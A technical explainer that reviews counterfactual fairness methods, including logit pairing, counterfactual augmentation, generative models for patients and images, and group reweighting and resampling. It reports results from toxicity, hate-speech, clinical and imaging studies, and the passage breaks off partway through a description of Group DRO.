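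They measured fairness on comments from a different forum, where identity terms are more common. The counterfactual gap here is the average change in predicted probability when one identity term replaces another in a non-toxic comment of at most ten tokens. The last two columns show how much the true negative rate (the share of non-toxic comments classified as non-toxic) and the true positive rate differ, on average, between pairs of identity terms.

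| Method | Counterfactual gap, training terms | Counterfactual gap, held-out terms | True negative gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
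| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Pairing at λ = 1 removed 95% of the counterfactual gap on the training terms, while augmentation removed 9%. On artificial non-toxic sentences, augmentation widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

Overall performance hardly changed. Every method had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.962 and 0.964 on Wikipedia test comments. But identity terms are less common in those comments, so this AUC might not reflect a change that affects only comments with such terms. In forum comments that mention identity groups, the methods that reduced the counterfactual gap did recognise more of the non-toxic comments and fewer of the toxic ones.

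Strong pairing had mixed effects on the gaps between groups too. At λ = 1 the true negative gap fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the true positive gap rose from 0.082 to 0.104, so the share of abuse the model caught varied more depending on which group was mentioned. The weakest penalty, λ = 0.05, was the only setting that improved on standard training in all four columns, but a developer who tuned λ only to minimise the counterfactual gap would not choose it.

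On held-out terms, pairing at λ = 1 reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.084, and blindness left it almost unchanged. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the list of terms, which developers need to extend as new terms come into use.

A student replication, *Replication of Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found the same general trends, but pairing did worse and augmentation did better than in the original, so the ranking of the two methods is less certain than it appears in the table.

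Google has since added pairing to its TensorFlow software. TensorFlow's guide, *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, advises developers, before they use the method, to count "flips", cases where a swap changes the classifier's decision, and to consider how much harm each could do. It warns that pairing may affect performance for particular groups, which developers should check separately. It also says the method is not meant for predictions about individuals, although researchers have applied it to health records.

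### When a swap should change the label

Some swaps of an identity term change the meaning of a sentence enough that the label should change too. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Training a classifier to give both sentences the same score makes it either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark, and missing the insult hurts the group that the method is supposed to protect.

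Asymmetric pairs should be rarer among non-toxic comments. A harmless comment usually stays harmless when its identity term is swapped, but a comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group becomes harmless after most swaps. Garg and colleagues therefore tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments.

Pairing only non-toxic comments did not preserve the counterfactual gap for toxic ones. With λ = 1, that gap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, close to the 0.010 that resulted from pairing all comments. The cause was the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Under standard training, the average cosine similarity between identity terms was 0.25, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairing non-toxic comments at λ = 5 raised it to 0.81. When two terms have almost identical embeddings, the model cannot easily distinguish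 them in toxic comments either.

An error analysis linked this to missed abuse. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the model with λ = 5 missed 83 that the standard model had caught, and caught 20 that the standard model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20. Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the newly missed comments. Identity terms are also more common in toxic comments, so a model that ignores them loses a clue that was often right. This more general effect may explain the other 56.

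### Pairing only plausible swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to identify asymmetric pairs automatically. Their method swaps the identity term in a sentence for each of the others on a list of 77, and keeps only the swaps that make the sentence at least as likely as the original. They measured likelihood with GPT-2, an early language model that gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the sentence's log-likelihood.

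This filter depends on the stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training data. GPT-2 probably assigns a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism when it mentions Muslims than when it mentions most other groups. If the original sentence mentions Muslims, the filter will reject most swaps, and the classifier can remain sensitive to the group named. When many groups are equally plausible in a sentence, the filter keeps more swaps and the penalty still applies.

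Three annotators, all from the research team, checked the filter by choosing which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood. Their choices matched the filter's 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Likelihood is therefore only a rough guide to whether a swap preserves the label.

The researchers then trained classifiers based on BERT, another language model, on about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab and 11,000 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They set λ to 0.2. In the table, F1 combines the share of hateful posts that the model flags with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. The counterfactual gap is measured on artificial sentences in which the group should not matter. The last two columns give the standard deviation across identity terms, in percentage points.

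| Posts | Method | F1 | Counterfactual gap | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Standard training | 73.30 | 1.99 | 38.3 | 23.0 |
| Gab | Pairing, all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.02 | 1.98 | 39.6 | 20.1 |
| Gab | Pairing, plausible swaps | 73.31 | 0.87 | 37.5 | 20.5 |
| Stormfront | Standard training | 78.52 | 1.16 | 40.8 | 25.3 |
| Stormfront | Pairing, all swaps of non-hateful posts | 77.62 | 0.98 | 42.5 | 26.2 |
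| Stormfront | Pairing, plausible swaps | 81.99 | 0.53 | 42.8 | 23.1 |

Training on pairs made by plausible swaps of identity terms cut the counterfactual gap by more than half on both Gab and Stormfront without lowering F1. Hiding the identity terms lowered F1 by 2 points on Gab and almost 8 on Stormfront, which suggests that the target's identity helps a model recognise hate speech.

The filter may not account for all of the increase in F1 on Stormfront. Pairing each post with a version in which a random word replaced the identity term also raised F1 there, to 80.62, although it lowered F1 on Gab to 66.45. The method also did little to reduce the large differences in true positive rates across groups. It did more to even out false positive rates. On New York Times sentences, which contain almost no hate speech, the spread of these rates fell from 6.6 to 2.4 points for the Gab model and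 from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront model.

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, used the same filter to augment the training data instead of pairing examples. They produced 49,104 swapped posts from 2,649 Dutch posts that mention a social group. Training on the swapped posts raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79. On short template sentences, the equalized-odds gap between groups fell from 0.53 to 0.11 and the demographic-parity gap from 0.38 to 0.06. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain in accuracy may come from the larger training set.

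The counterfactual gap fell from 0.36 to 0.001 on harmless templates, which put a group's name after words such as "hug", but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on toxic templates, which use words such as "destroy". Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise, as the filter had accepted ungrammatical Dutch and phrases such as "coming out as young". Another possibility is that the original model flagged many sentences because they named a group, which would have made it consistent on toxic templates for the wrong reason.

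### Writing better counterfactual sentences

Most of these methods swap words from a fixed list, which causes errors when a word has several meanings or the list is incomplete. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) describes a gender-swapping program that turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses". The program also left "herself" unchanged in a sentence it had otherwise made male.

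FairFlow trains a language model to rewrite whole sentences. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and the method proceeds in four steps.

1. A classifier learns from the pair what distinguishes the two groups, and finds other gendered words in a large collection of text.
2. A second network produces a counterpart for each of these words, which creates the swap list automatically.
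3. The program swaps words using the list. One language model then detects words that look out of place, and another replaces them.
4. A text generator trains on the original and corrected sentences, and learns to write counterfactual sentences itself.

Tokpo and Calders tested augmentation on three tasks: sorting biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, detecting toxic comments, and predicting from the facts of a human rights case whether the defendant was a Central or Eastern European state. They deliberately unbalanced the training data for occupations and toxicity. For example, women made up only 12% of the biographies in one occupation class. They left the court data fairly balanced, and the model trained on the original cases showed no gap between the sexes, so augmentation had no bias to remove. The test sets had equal numbers of men and women in each class.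 For occupations and toxicity, the table compares word swaps with two versions of FairFlow, one that starts from a manually compiled list and one that builds its own.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Original only | 91.20% | 0.133 | 0.151 |
| Occupations | With word swaps | 92.53% | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Occupations | With FairFlow, manual list | 92.97% | 0.044 | 0.065 |
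| Occupations | With FairFlow, automatic list | 92.81% | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| Toxicity | Original only | 88.50% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Toxicity | With word swaps | 90.25% | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Toxicity | With FairFlow, manual list | 90.75% | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Toxicity | With FairFlow, automatic list | 90.00% | 0.040 | 0.080 |

Most of the improvement came from augmentation itself, and better grammar added little. The automatic list saves work, but on the toxicity task it left a larger true positive gap than simple word swaps.

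Augmentation did much better here than in the experiment of Garg and colleagues, probably because it suits the bias that Tokpo and Calders created. Adding a copy of every biography with the gender swapped and the label unchanged gives each occupation class as many men as women, so gender no longer predicts the label. Ignoring gender also improves a model's accuracy on the balanced test sets, so the gain may not carry over to data as imbalanced as the training set.

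*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) provides weaker evidence because it used a small, controlled set of short sentences. Simple gender swaps reduced the accuracy gap between the sexes from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points, but lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%. More varied sentences, paraphrased by a large language model, raised accuracy to 99.1% but reduced the gap only to 1.9 points.

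### Counterfactual training of language models

Developers can also apply swaps to the general text a language model learns from before it is trained for a particular task. *Rewriting History* (2025) changed the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions. The models had done better on sentences that match a stereotype than on sentences that contradict it, and the swaps narrowed this gap. The improvement was larger in the one-billion-parameter model, which had been more biased at the start.

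Fine-tuning an existing model on swapped sentences can damage its language ability. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) attribute this to swapped text that doesn't resemble ordinary writing, in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They used a larger language model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then dropped the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the model being trained. In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

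| Fine-tuning data | BERT, stereotype score | BERT, language score | GPT-2, stereotype score | GPT-2, language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Word swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Rewritten swaps | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost language ability, but BERT's stereotype score improved by only about two points in total. Parihar and colleagues then trained the models to classify occupations from biographies. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was about the same with rewritten swaps as with simple ones. On three other language tasks, accuracy was equal or somewhat higher with rewritten swaps.

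Chatbots are harder to test because they write free text instead of choosing a label. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They divided the pairs by whether the answers should match, which is again the problem of asymmetric counterfactuals. Cooking advice, for instance, should not depend on the user's race, but a list of notable female filmmakers should differ from a list of male ones. The answers should match for 1,737 pairs and differ for 379, and either is acceptable for the other 466.

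Demir and colleagues trained a language model with four billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scores them. Training then makes the responses that score above average for that prompt more likely. This standard procedure made responses more helpful but also increased bias. The reward model gave higher scores to content tailored to the group that the prompt mentions, so the language model learned to write differently for different groups.

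The closest equivalent of pairing is to penalise differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This worked well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly in free text. In one example, small differences at each word added up to different answers about the role of a change management executive. The model described a female executive as a champion of gender inclusion but did not give her male counterpart that duty.

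The most successful method compares rewards instead of words. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the responses to them, and r the reward. The function τ swaps the gendered or racial words in a response. Training adds a correction that reduces

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is the average over responses. Take x to be the prompt about a woman. The first term compares the responses written for her with those written for the man, after changing "he" to "she". Because the reward model scores both sets under the same prompt, any general preference for one prompt cancels out, and what remains reflects the quality of the responses.

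Models trained this way received the highest ratings for equal treatment in free text, and their helpfulness was close to that of the model with standard training. Three other language models gave the ratings, and their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance. All four methods that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it.

Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture that included pairs whose answers should differ, applying the correction only to pairs whose answers should match. The model's free-text answers were again more equal than after standard training, but the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grew as large as under standard training. The model also answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently.

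## Generating counterfactual patients and faces

Changing the race field in a Black patient's hospital record isn't enough to show what the record would contain if the patient were white, because race may also have influenced many of the diagnoses, prescriptions and test orders. A face or an X-ray has no field to change. For such data, developers train a neural network, the generator, to produce the counterfactual example. The generator follows the same steps of abduction, action and prediction as the test-score calculation, but learns the equations from data.

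### How an autoencoder produces a counterfactual

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, u, which represent the person's background factors, and the decoder rebuilds the record from u and A. Generating a counterfactual takes three steps.

1. Encode the record x and the attribute a. The encoder outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws a value of u.
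2. Replace a with another value a′.
3. Decode u with a′, which gives a counterfactual record x′ and a counterfactual outcome y′.

This works only if u carries no information about A. If the encoder in the test-score example copied the score into u, the decoder could rebuild every score while ignoring A, and the counterfactual for an applicant who scored 58 would still be 58. Training therefore pushes u to have the same distribution in every group. A copied score doesn't, because scores average ten points higher when A = 1. The encoder has to remove the difference between the groups, and the decoder has to use A to restore it.

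Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained an autoencoder of this kind on hospital records by minimising the average of

−λ₁ log p(x | u, a) − λ₂ log p(y | u, a) + λ₃ D(q(u), p(u)) + λ₄ Σₖ D(q(u | a = k), p(u))

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction of the record and the outcome. In the other two, p(u) is a standard bell curve, q(u) is the distribution of the encoded values, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The last term compares each group's encoded values with the same bell curve, which also pushes the groups' values to resemble one another.

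### Equal predictions only when the outcomes match

Counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it requires the same prediction for a patient and their counterfactual even if the two would have had different outcomes. Suppose a woman survives her hospital stay but would have died had she been a man. Giving both versions the same risk makes the prediction wrong for at least one of them. Pfohl and colleagues assume that overestimating risk leads to unnecessary treatment and underestimating it leaves disease untreated, so every patient benefits most from an accurate prediction. Their criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires

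P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a} = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a′} = y, A = a)

The added condition fixes the outcome at the same value y in the actual and counterfactual worlds. This is equalized odds applied to an individual, with the same weakness. If discriminatory care would have kept a patient in hospital longer, the criterion treats the longer stay as a legitimate reason for a different prediction.

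The classifier's loss has three parts:

ℓ(f(x, a), y) + λ_CF Σ ℓ(f(x′, a′), y′) + λ_CLP Σ 1[y = y′] (g(x′, a′) − g(x, a))²

The sums run over the other values of the attribute. The first part is the error on the real patient, and the second is the error on the generated patients, with their generated outcomes as labels. The third is the pairing penalty from text classification, with squared differences between logits. The factor 1[y = y′] equals 1 when the outcomes match and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to pairs with the same outcome.

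In practice, the classifier received u and a instead of the full record. The second part of the loss also mattered less than one would expect from the formula. Pfohl and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest pairing penalty on validation data, and λ_CF was zero in half of their 30 final models.

### Results for 129,633 inpatients

The data came from 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital since 2010 who stayed more than 24 hours. The models used only information recorded by midnight on the day of admission to predict whether a patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in hospital (2.3% did). Each record had 368,117 yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular diagnosis or prescription appeared in the patient's history.

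The table gives the results with race and ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. The counterfactual gap is the average squared difference in logits between patients and their counterfactuals with the same outcome.

| Penalty λ_CLP | AUC, long stay | Counterfactual gap | AUC, mortality | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
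| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

For long stays, all of the accuracy loss appeared with the penalty weight set to zero, probably because replacing the full record with u discards detail. Adding the penalty then removed nearly all of the counterfactual gap without reducing accuracy further. For mortality, the AUC fell by 0.034 without the penalty and by another 0.059 with the penalty at its strongest setting.

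The drop in AUC also depended on the attribute. With sex instead of race, the mortality AUC was still 0.872 at λ_CLP = 1 but fell to 0.760 at λ_CLP = 10.

Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race in the generated data lowered the model's predicted chance of a long stay on average, and changing another patient's race to Black raised it, even though the outcome stayed the same. Modest penalties removed most of this effect.

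They did much less for accuracy within each group. These are the AUCs for long stays:

| Group | Patients | Standard training | λ_CLP = 0 | λ_CLP = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 17,465 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Black | 5,202 | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Hispanic | 21,978 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.854 |
| Other | 11,004 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Unknown | 3,593 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| White | 70,391 | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.837 |

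At the strongest penalty, five of the six groups had a lower AUC than under standard training. The AUC gap between the best and worst groups narrowed only from 0.076 to 0.064, mainly because the best group's AUC fell. The gap between white and Black patients grew from 0.009 to 0.014.

For mortality, the gap between the best and worst groups widened from 0.095 to 0.130. The AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.768 for white patients but only from 0.899 to 0.890 for Black patients. This comparison is unreliable because the test set held a tenth of the patients and so probably contained only about ten deaths among Black patients.

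### Fair only inside the generator

These experiments measure counterfactual gaps between real patients and patients generated by the autoencoder. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may fit the observations yet differ arbitrarily from the process that produced the records. A model that looks fair when tested against generated patients may therefore be unfair in practice.

The test scores show how this can happen. Suppose U is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10. Two generators agree that X = 50 + U when A = 0, but disagree about A = 1:

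Rank-keeping: X = 60 + U

Rank-reversing: X = 60 − U

Both generators spread the scores evenly from 40 to 60 in the group with A = 0 and from 50 to 70 in the other, and in both U is independent of A. No amount of data on real applicants could distinguish them. An applicant with A = 0 and a score of 58 has a counterfactual score of 68 under the rank-keeping generator and 52 under the rank-reversing one. A classifier that learned to treat 58 and 52 alike would be fair under the rank-reversing generator and unfair under the rank-keeping one.

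A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same answer. For a single score, it is enough to assume that people keep their rank when A changes, which rules out the reversal. An image has thousands of pixels and no obvious ranking. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) extends the idea of rank to such data by choosing the mapping with the least total change. The paper proves that this mapping is unique under certain conditions, which in the basic case include a known causal graph and no hidden factor that influences both the image and its causes.

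The method was tested on points from ellipses, where the task is to predict where a point would lie at a different angle and the right answer is known exactly. Its average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method. But the proof does not show that real people would keep their rank, so a developer still has to defend that assumption.

*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) deals with unidentifiable cases by adding a penalty that keeps each counterfactual close to the original. In the example, the average change is 10 points under the rank-keeping generator and 12.5 under the rank-reversing one, so the penalty favours keeping ranks. However, it doesn't show which generator matches the true process, and too strong a penalty could understate the effect of A.

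For health records, even the causal graph is usually unknown. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a fairness audit for clinical risk models, gives this as a reason for using a weaker test. The audit shifts known proxies towards another group's average, and the paper does not claim that the result is a causal counterfactual.

### Later generators

Forcing u to be independent of A can remove too much information from it. Suppose the women in a dataset are older than the men on average. Sex does not cause a person's year of birth, but an autoencoder that removes every trace of sex from u may then change a patient's age along with their sex. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, raise this objection to the model of Pfohl and colleagues. They use two sets of background factors, one for features that A affects and one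 for all other features. Only the set for affected features must be independent of A, and the other features keep their values in the counterfactual. The developer has to decide which features A affects but does not need a complete causal graph.

On the Adult census data, this reduced the error in the estimated effect of sex on income to 0.092, from 0.179 with an autoencoder like Pfohl's. Kim and colleagues also added or removed moustaches in celebrity photographs. A separate classifier identified the person's sex correctly after 93.9% of the edits, compared with 84.7% for the older design. It was right about the moustache only about half the time, so many edits may not have worked.

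*Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) also splits the background factors in two and trains the classifier on the part that should contain no sensitive information.

Adversarial methods train two networks against each other. In a generative adversarial network, one produces examples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) uses such a network to generate counterfactual versions of only the features that A affects, then penalises the classifier if its predictions change in response. The method has a theoretical guarantee of counterfactual fairness, but any such guarantee needs assumptions that make the counterfactuals identifiable. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) instead uses adversarial training to infer the background factors. It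 then applies a counterfactual penalty, using alternative values of A drawn at random or selected by an adversarial procedure.

For images, many developers now use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. A text prompt guides each step. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a medical image as follows.

1. Train the diffusion model further on medical images, with each patient's age, sex and race or skin tone in the prompt where available.
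2. Run the process backwards from a real image to find noise that would lead to it.
3. At each step, the model combines its prediction for the prompt with its prediction for an empty prompt. Adjust the numbers that represent the empty prompt until the process reproduces the original image closely. This is null-text inversion.
4. Change the race or sex in the prompt, keep the adjusted numbers, and generate the image again.

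Steps 2 and 3 perform abduction, because the noise and the adjusted numbers encode the patient's individual characteristics. The identification problem remains, because the model learned what race looks like from associations in its training images.

### Checking a generated counterfactual

No one can compare a generated patient with the real counterfactual, so researchers test properties that any correct counterfactual must have. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives three such tests from the theory of causal models. Write F(x, a, a′) for the counterfactual of image x when the attribute changes from a to a′. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives the calculations:

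| Test | What should happen | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Asking for no change returns the original | Pixel difference between x and F(x, a, a) |
| Reversibility | Changing A and changing it back returns the original | Pixel difference between x and F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a) |
| Effectiveness | The image shows the requested attribute | Difference between a′ and the attribute that a classifier reads from F(x, a, a′) |

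A generator must pass all of these tests together. One that always returns the original image is useless, but it scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. The effectiveness score depends on the quality of the classifier, which *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) calls a "pseudo-oracle". If the classifier relies on a shortcut feature, the generator can pass the effectiveness test by reproducing that feature.

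Passing all three tests does not show that a counterfactual is right. The rank-reversing generator passes them because it returns 58 when no change is requested, and changing A turns 58 into 52 and back into 58. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues give the same warning about their own results on chest X-rays. A classifier recognised race in real images with an AUC of 95.34%. After edits to race, the AUC differed from this by 0.05 percentage points with their method and by 8.64 with an earlier autoencoder. The small difference shows that their edits produce the requested appearance, but not that a particular patient would have looked that way.

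Developers can also check that an edit does not change features it should not affect. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) measured how much a patient's apparent age changed when a generator added or removed fluid around the lungs. Age can cause this condition but cannot be changed by it. A generator that followed statistical associations in both directions shifted apparent age by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 for one that followed the causal graph.

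### Results in medical images and health records

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether better counterfactuals make better training data. They selected chest X-rays so that sex predicted the lung condition, then added one synthetic image per real image with the association reversed. The edits changed the disease rather than the patient's sex, so they broke the association but did not produce counterfactual examples in the usual sense. The table shows results on X-rays from a different collection, after training with labels for 10% of the images.

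| Training data | AUC | Gap between sexes | AUC gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.873 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| With edits that change only the disease | 0.891 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| With edits that follow associations | 0.894 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| With edits that follow the causal graph | 0.897 | 0.019 | 0.067 |

All three kinds of edit raised the AUC and reduced the age gap, but the gap between the sexes barely changed. Edits that follow associations helped least with age, probably because making a patient healthy also made them look younger, which strengthened the link between age and disease.

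The causal graph added little to accuracy. Across 21 combinations of bias and label availability on the original collection, the average AUC was 78.9% with real images only, 81.5% with edits that follow associations and 81.7% with causal edits. Entirely new images from the causal generator raised it to 82.3%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rebalancing the data. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the graph's arrows in an experiment on coloured digits, the causal generator did no better than the worse of the two alternatives.

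Jia and colleagues combined edits of race, sex or age with edits of the disease and with entirely new images. They compared this mixture with a common form of augmentation that generates new images from the disease label alone. On chest X-rays from the same source as the training data, average AUC rose by 0.003, while the largest AUC gap between races fell by 32.5% and the largest between age groups fell by 21.8%. On X-rays from another source, these gaps fell by 43.7% and 35.8%, respectively.

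On skin images, the gap between skin tones fell by 61.6%. However, Jia and colleagues trained the generator on all 10,480 images in the skin dataset, apparently including the test images, which may have inflated this result. Edits from a single source reduced the gaps less reliably than the mixture did, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from changing the sensitive attribute.

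*FairGen* (2026) also reports a gain from synthetic medical images. On chest X-rays, a model trained with images from an ordinary diffusion model had an AUC of 0.76 for female patients and 0.71 for male patients. Training with FairGen's images raised the AUC for male patients to 0.74.

A large language model can generate counterfactual versions of tabular records. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, gave a language model with eight billion parameters a person's record and asked what the record would contain if the person's race were different. They used records of children with suspected urinary infections and of criminal defendants in the COMPAS data. They then estimated a causal graph from each dataset and discarded the counterfactual records that violated it, which were 31.9% of the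 children's and 22.8% of the defendants'. The graphs may be wrong, because the method used to estimate them assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes.

Anderson and colleagues compared the classifier's internal activations for real and counterfactual records, then shifted the activations at prediction time to counteract the difference, without retraining the classifier. With the language model's records, the counterfactual gap fell by 0.018 to 0.088, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. With records in which only the race field changed, the gap fell by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four tests, and accuracy fell by up to 5.5 points. In the fourth test, on COMPAS, the gap rose by 0.165. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because these simpler counterfactuals left features correlated with race unchanged.

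## Reweighting and resampling the groups

Reweighting and resampling do not require counterfactual examples. The developer has to know each training example's group, and usually its label, but does not have to know what the sensitive attribute causes. However, these methods act on groups and do not ensure counterfactual fairness.

### Weights for a training set of 1,000 people

Suppose a training set gives people a positive label if they repaid a loan. In group 1, 360 of 600 people (60%) have a positive label, compared with 120 of 400 (30%) in group 2. A model can therefore lower its loss by using a person's group, or a proxy for it, to predict the label.

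Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, remove this association without changing any labels. They give each example the weight

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have attribute a and label y if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have both. In the example, 48% of all labels are positive, so group 2 would have 0.4 × 0.48 × 1,000 = 192 positives if group and label were independent. It has only 120, so each gets a weight of 192/120 = 1.60.

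Another scheme gives the same total weight to every cell, meaning each combination of group and label. With 1,000 people in four cells, each cell should count as 250 people, so each person's weight is 250 divided by the number of people in their cell.

| Cell | People | Kamiran and Calders's weight | Equal-cell weight | People after subsampling | Rows after oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
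| Group 1, positive | 360 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 120 | 360 |
| Group 1, negative | 240 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 120 | 360 |
| Group 2, positive | 120 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 120 | 360 |
| Group 2, negative | 280 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 120 | 360 |

With Kamiran and Calders's weights, the cells count as 288, 312, 192 and 208 people. Both groups now have a positive rate of 48% and keep their original shares of the total weight. Equal-cell weights also remove the association, but they move both rates to 50% and give the smaller group as much influence as the larger one. The AIF360 software library has a function that calculates Kamiran and Calders's weights.

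Balancing the groups without regard to the label would not remove the association between group and label. Weights of 0.83 for group 1 and 1.25 for group 2 give each group half the total weight, but the positive rates stay at 60% and 30%.

### Dropping or repeating examples

Subsampling balances the cells by discarding people from the larger ones. The smallest cell has 120 members, so the developer keeps all of them and draws 120 at random from each of the other three. This leaves 480 people for training and discards 520.

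Oversampling repeats examples until every cell is as large as the largest, which has 360 members. Each positive in group 2 then appears three times, and the training set grows to 1,440 rows. It discards no data, but the repeats add no new information, and a flexible model may memorise them.

Resampling can also have the same effect as Kamiran and Calders's weights. The developer drops 72 positives from group 1 and 72 negatives from group 2, then duplicates 72 negatives from group 1 and 72 positives from group 2. The training set still has 1,000 rows, and both groups now have a positive rate of 48%.

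### Which fairness criterion each scheme favours

Kamiran and Calders's weights push a model towards demographic parity. With standard training, a model whose only feature is a perfect proxy for the group would predict success for everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, a gap of 100 percentage points. The weights make failure slightly more common than success in both groups, so the model predicts failure for everyone and the gap disappears.

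The weights do not guarantee demographic parity, because they leave every label unchanged. If the features determine the label exactly, an accurate model will still predict success for 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

Equal-cell weights and resampling to equal cells push the model towards equalized odds and higher worst-group accuracy. The weighted error is then the simple average of four error rates, made up of each group's miss rate (the share of positives the model rejects) and false positive rate (the share of negatives it accepts). Under standard training, group 1's miss rate has 36% of the total weight and group 2's has 12%. Equal-cell weights give each of the four rates 25%. The error rates can still differ, since rates of 0, 0, 0 and 40% have the same average as four rates of 10%.

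Balancing can also distort predicted probabilities. In CelebA, about 15% of the people in the training photographs are blond, but cell balancing raises the share to 50%. A model trained on the balanced set will overestimate how likely a new person is to be blond unless the developer corrects its probabilities.

### How Group DRO changes the weights

Fixed weights depend on the size of each cell, not on how well the model handles it. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training according to each group's current loss. Its aim is to minimise the highest loss of any group, and it repeats these steps for each batch of examples:

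1. Calculate the average loss L_g for each group g.
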